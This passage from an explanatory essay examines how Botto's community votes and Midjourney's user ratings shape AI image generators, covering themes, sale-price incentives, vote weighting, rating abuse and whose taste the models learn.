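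Themes make the history harder to interpret. In some periods, a language model proposes ten themes, the community picks one, and the program adds it to every prompt. If the pictures became more botanical during a period called "Cosmic Garden", the theme could explain that without any change in taste.

So Botto's style could have changed for many reasons, and neither its account of the art engine nor the 2022 paper measures how much of the change came from voting. The project could test this with its archive of unseen pictures, by having taste models from different years each choose 350 from the same set. Since the generators and themes would be the same, any difference between the selections would come from the taste models and the votes that trained them.

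### Voting for what will sell

The community's rules for sharing money have changed too. At first, Botto used the proceeds of each auction to buy $BOTTO tokens and permanently remove them from circulation, which was meant to raise the value of the rest. Klingemann and colleagues point out that this encouraged people to vote for pictures that would sell for high prices. It is therefore unclear whether a vote reflects the voter's taste or the price they expect the picture to sell for.

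The more tokens a voter holds, the stronger this incentive is. The first 42 works sold for between 7 and 100 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network. If each holder gained her exact share of the price, someone with 1% of the tokens would gain 0.93 ETH more from a 100-ETH sale than from a 7-ETH one, or about $3,000 at the average rate the paper used. Someone with 0.01% would gain about $30 more. A small holder's vote also rarely decides the winner, so she loses almost nothing by voting for what she likes.

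Large holders have more to gain, and their votes count for more in choosing the weekly winner, but Botto reduces their influence on training. In its example, 500 votes from 500 people have more effect than 2,000 votes from one person. Botto doesn't give the formula, but taking the square root of each person's votes would produce this result, with totals of 500 and about 45. A picture could then win the auction place because of one large holder, while the taste model learned more from the runner-up.

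Training also ignores which picture won and how much it sold for, so one expensive sale can't directly change the taste model. But if voters choose pictures they expect to sell, their guesses about buyers still affect the model through their votes.

Voters' guesses about buyers may still contain a lot of personal taste, as guesses about the public did in the study by Leder and colleagues. But Botto's voters have better information, because they can look up what earlier works sold for. To separate personal taste from guesses about buyers, the project could ask some voters which picture they would keep and others which would sell for more, then compare the answers.

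By 2022, the community had changed the rules so that rewards also depended on people's contributions and voting behaviour, and some of the proceeds paid for servers. The new reward rules may have weakened the incentive to predict sales, but they could also reward people for voting often rather than carefully. Voters also campaign for pictures on Discord and Twitter, especially in the last 24 hours of a round, so a late vote may reflect a good argument or a voter's popularity as well as the picture.

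Midjourney used to reward people with free processing time based on how many pictures they rated, but stopped because of automation and abuse. In *Halting free-gpu rewards*, the company estimated that perhaps as much as 50% was abuse.

If half of the ratings are random clicks and real users prefer picture A to picture B 80% of the time, A will win 65% of the comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, its lead falls from 1.39 points to 0.62. Random clicks would hide much of the difference between the pictures, but A would still rank ahead of B.

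Midjourney later restored the rewards with new bot detection. Midjourney's *Complete Tasks* offers one hour of processing time to each of the day's top 2,000 raters. Some of its rating tasks build a user's own profile, while others help calibrate new models or choose pictures for a public page. Careless clicks on the shared tasks affect everyone, while those on a private profile mainly harm the rater.

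### Whose picture it is

Midjourney calibrates its generator with many users' choices, and a profile then adjusts it towards one person's taste. Botto learns the average taste of people who bought a token and chose to vote. These voters numbered more than 5,000 in 2022, but they may have little in common with the wider public or with artists.

The Midjourney user has more control over mistakes. She can rate more pictures, start another profile, return to an old code or turn personalisation off. But she can't tell from a code such as "q9qrcqo" which preferences the system has inferred. If it favours grey when she actually likes empty spaces, she has to work that out from the pictures.

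A single Botto voter can only try to outvote or persuade the others. Together, voters can also choose themes and decide which generators to add or remove. Klingemann is the only person who works on Botto's AI code, and he adjusts how votes affect the training. His adjustments are meant to help Botto learn from the community, but they also affect whose preferences count.

The painter's main profile would be little help with a particular work, since it might keep making the harbour's colours warmer. A moodboard of winter light would be better. Once she notices the lit window, she can describe it, and the editing model could add one to her favourite draft. These tools let her act on her change of aim, but none of them detects it.

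Botto's voters choose among finished pictures that nobody had in mind beforehand, and they can't ask for another draft in this way. To interpret the winning picture, a program then tries random combinations of words until it finds a title that matches. Next, language models write several descriptions, and the community picks the one that best fits Botto's voice.
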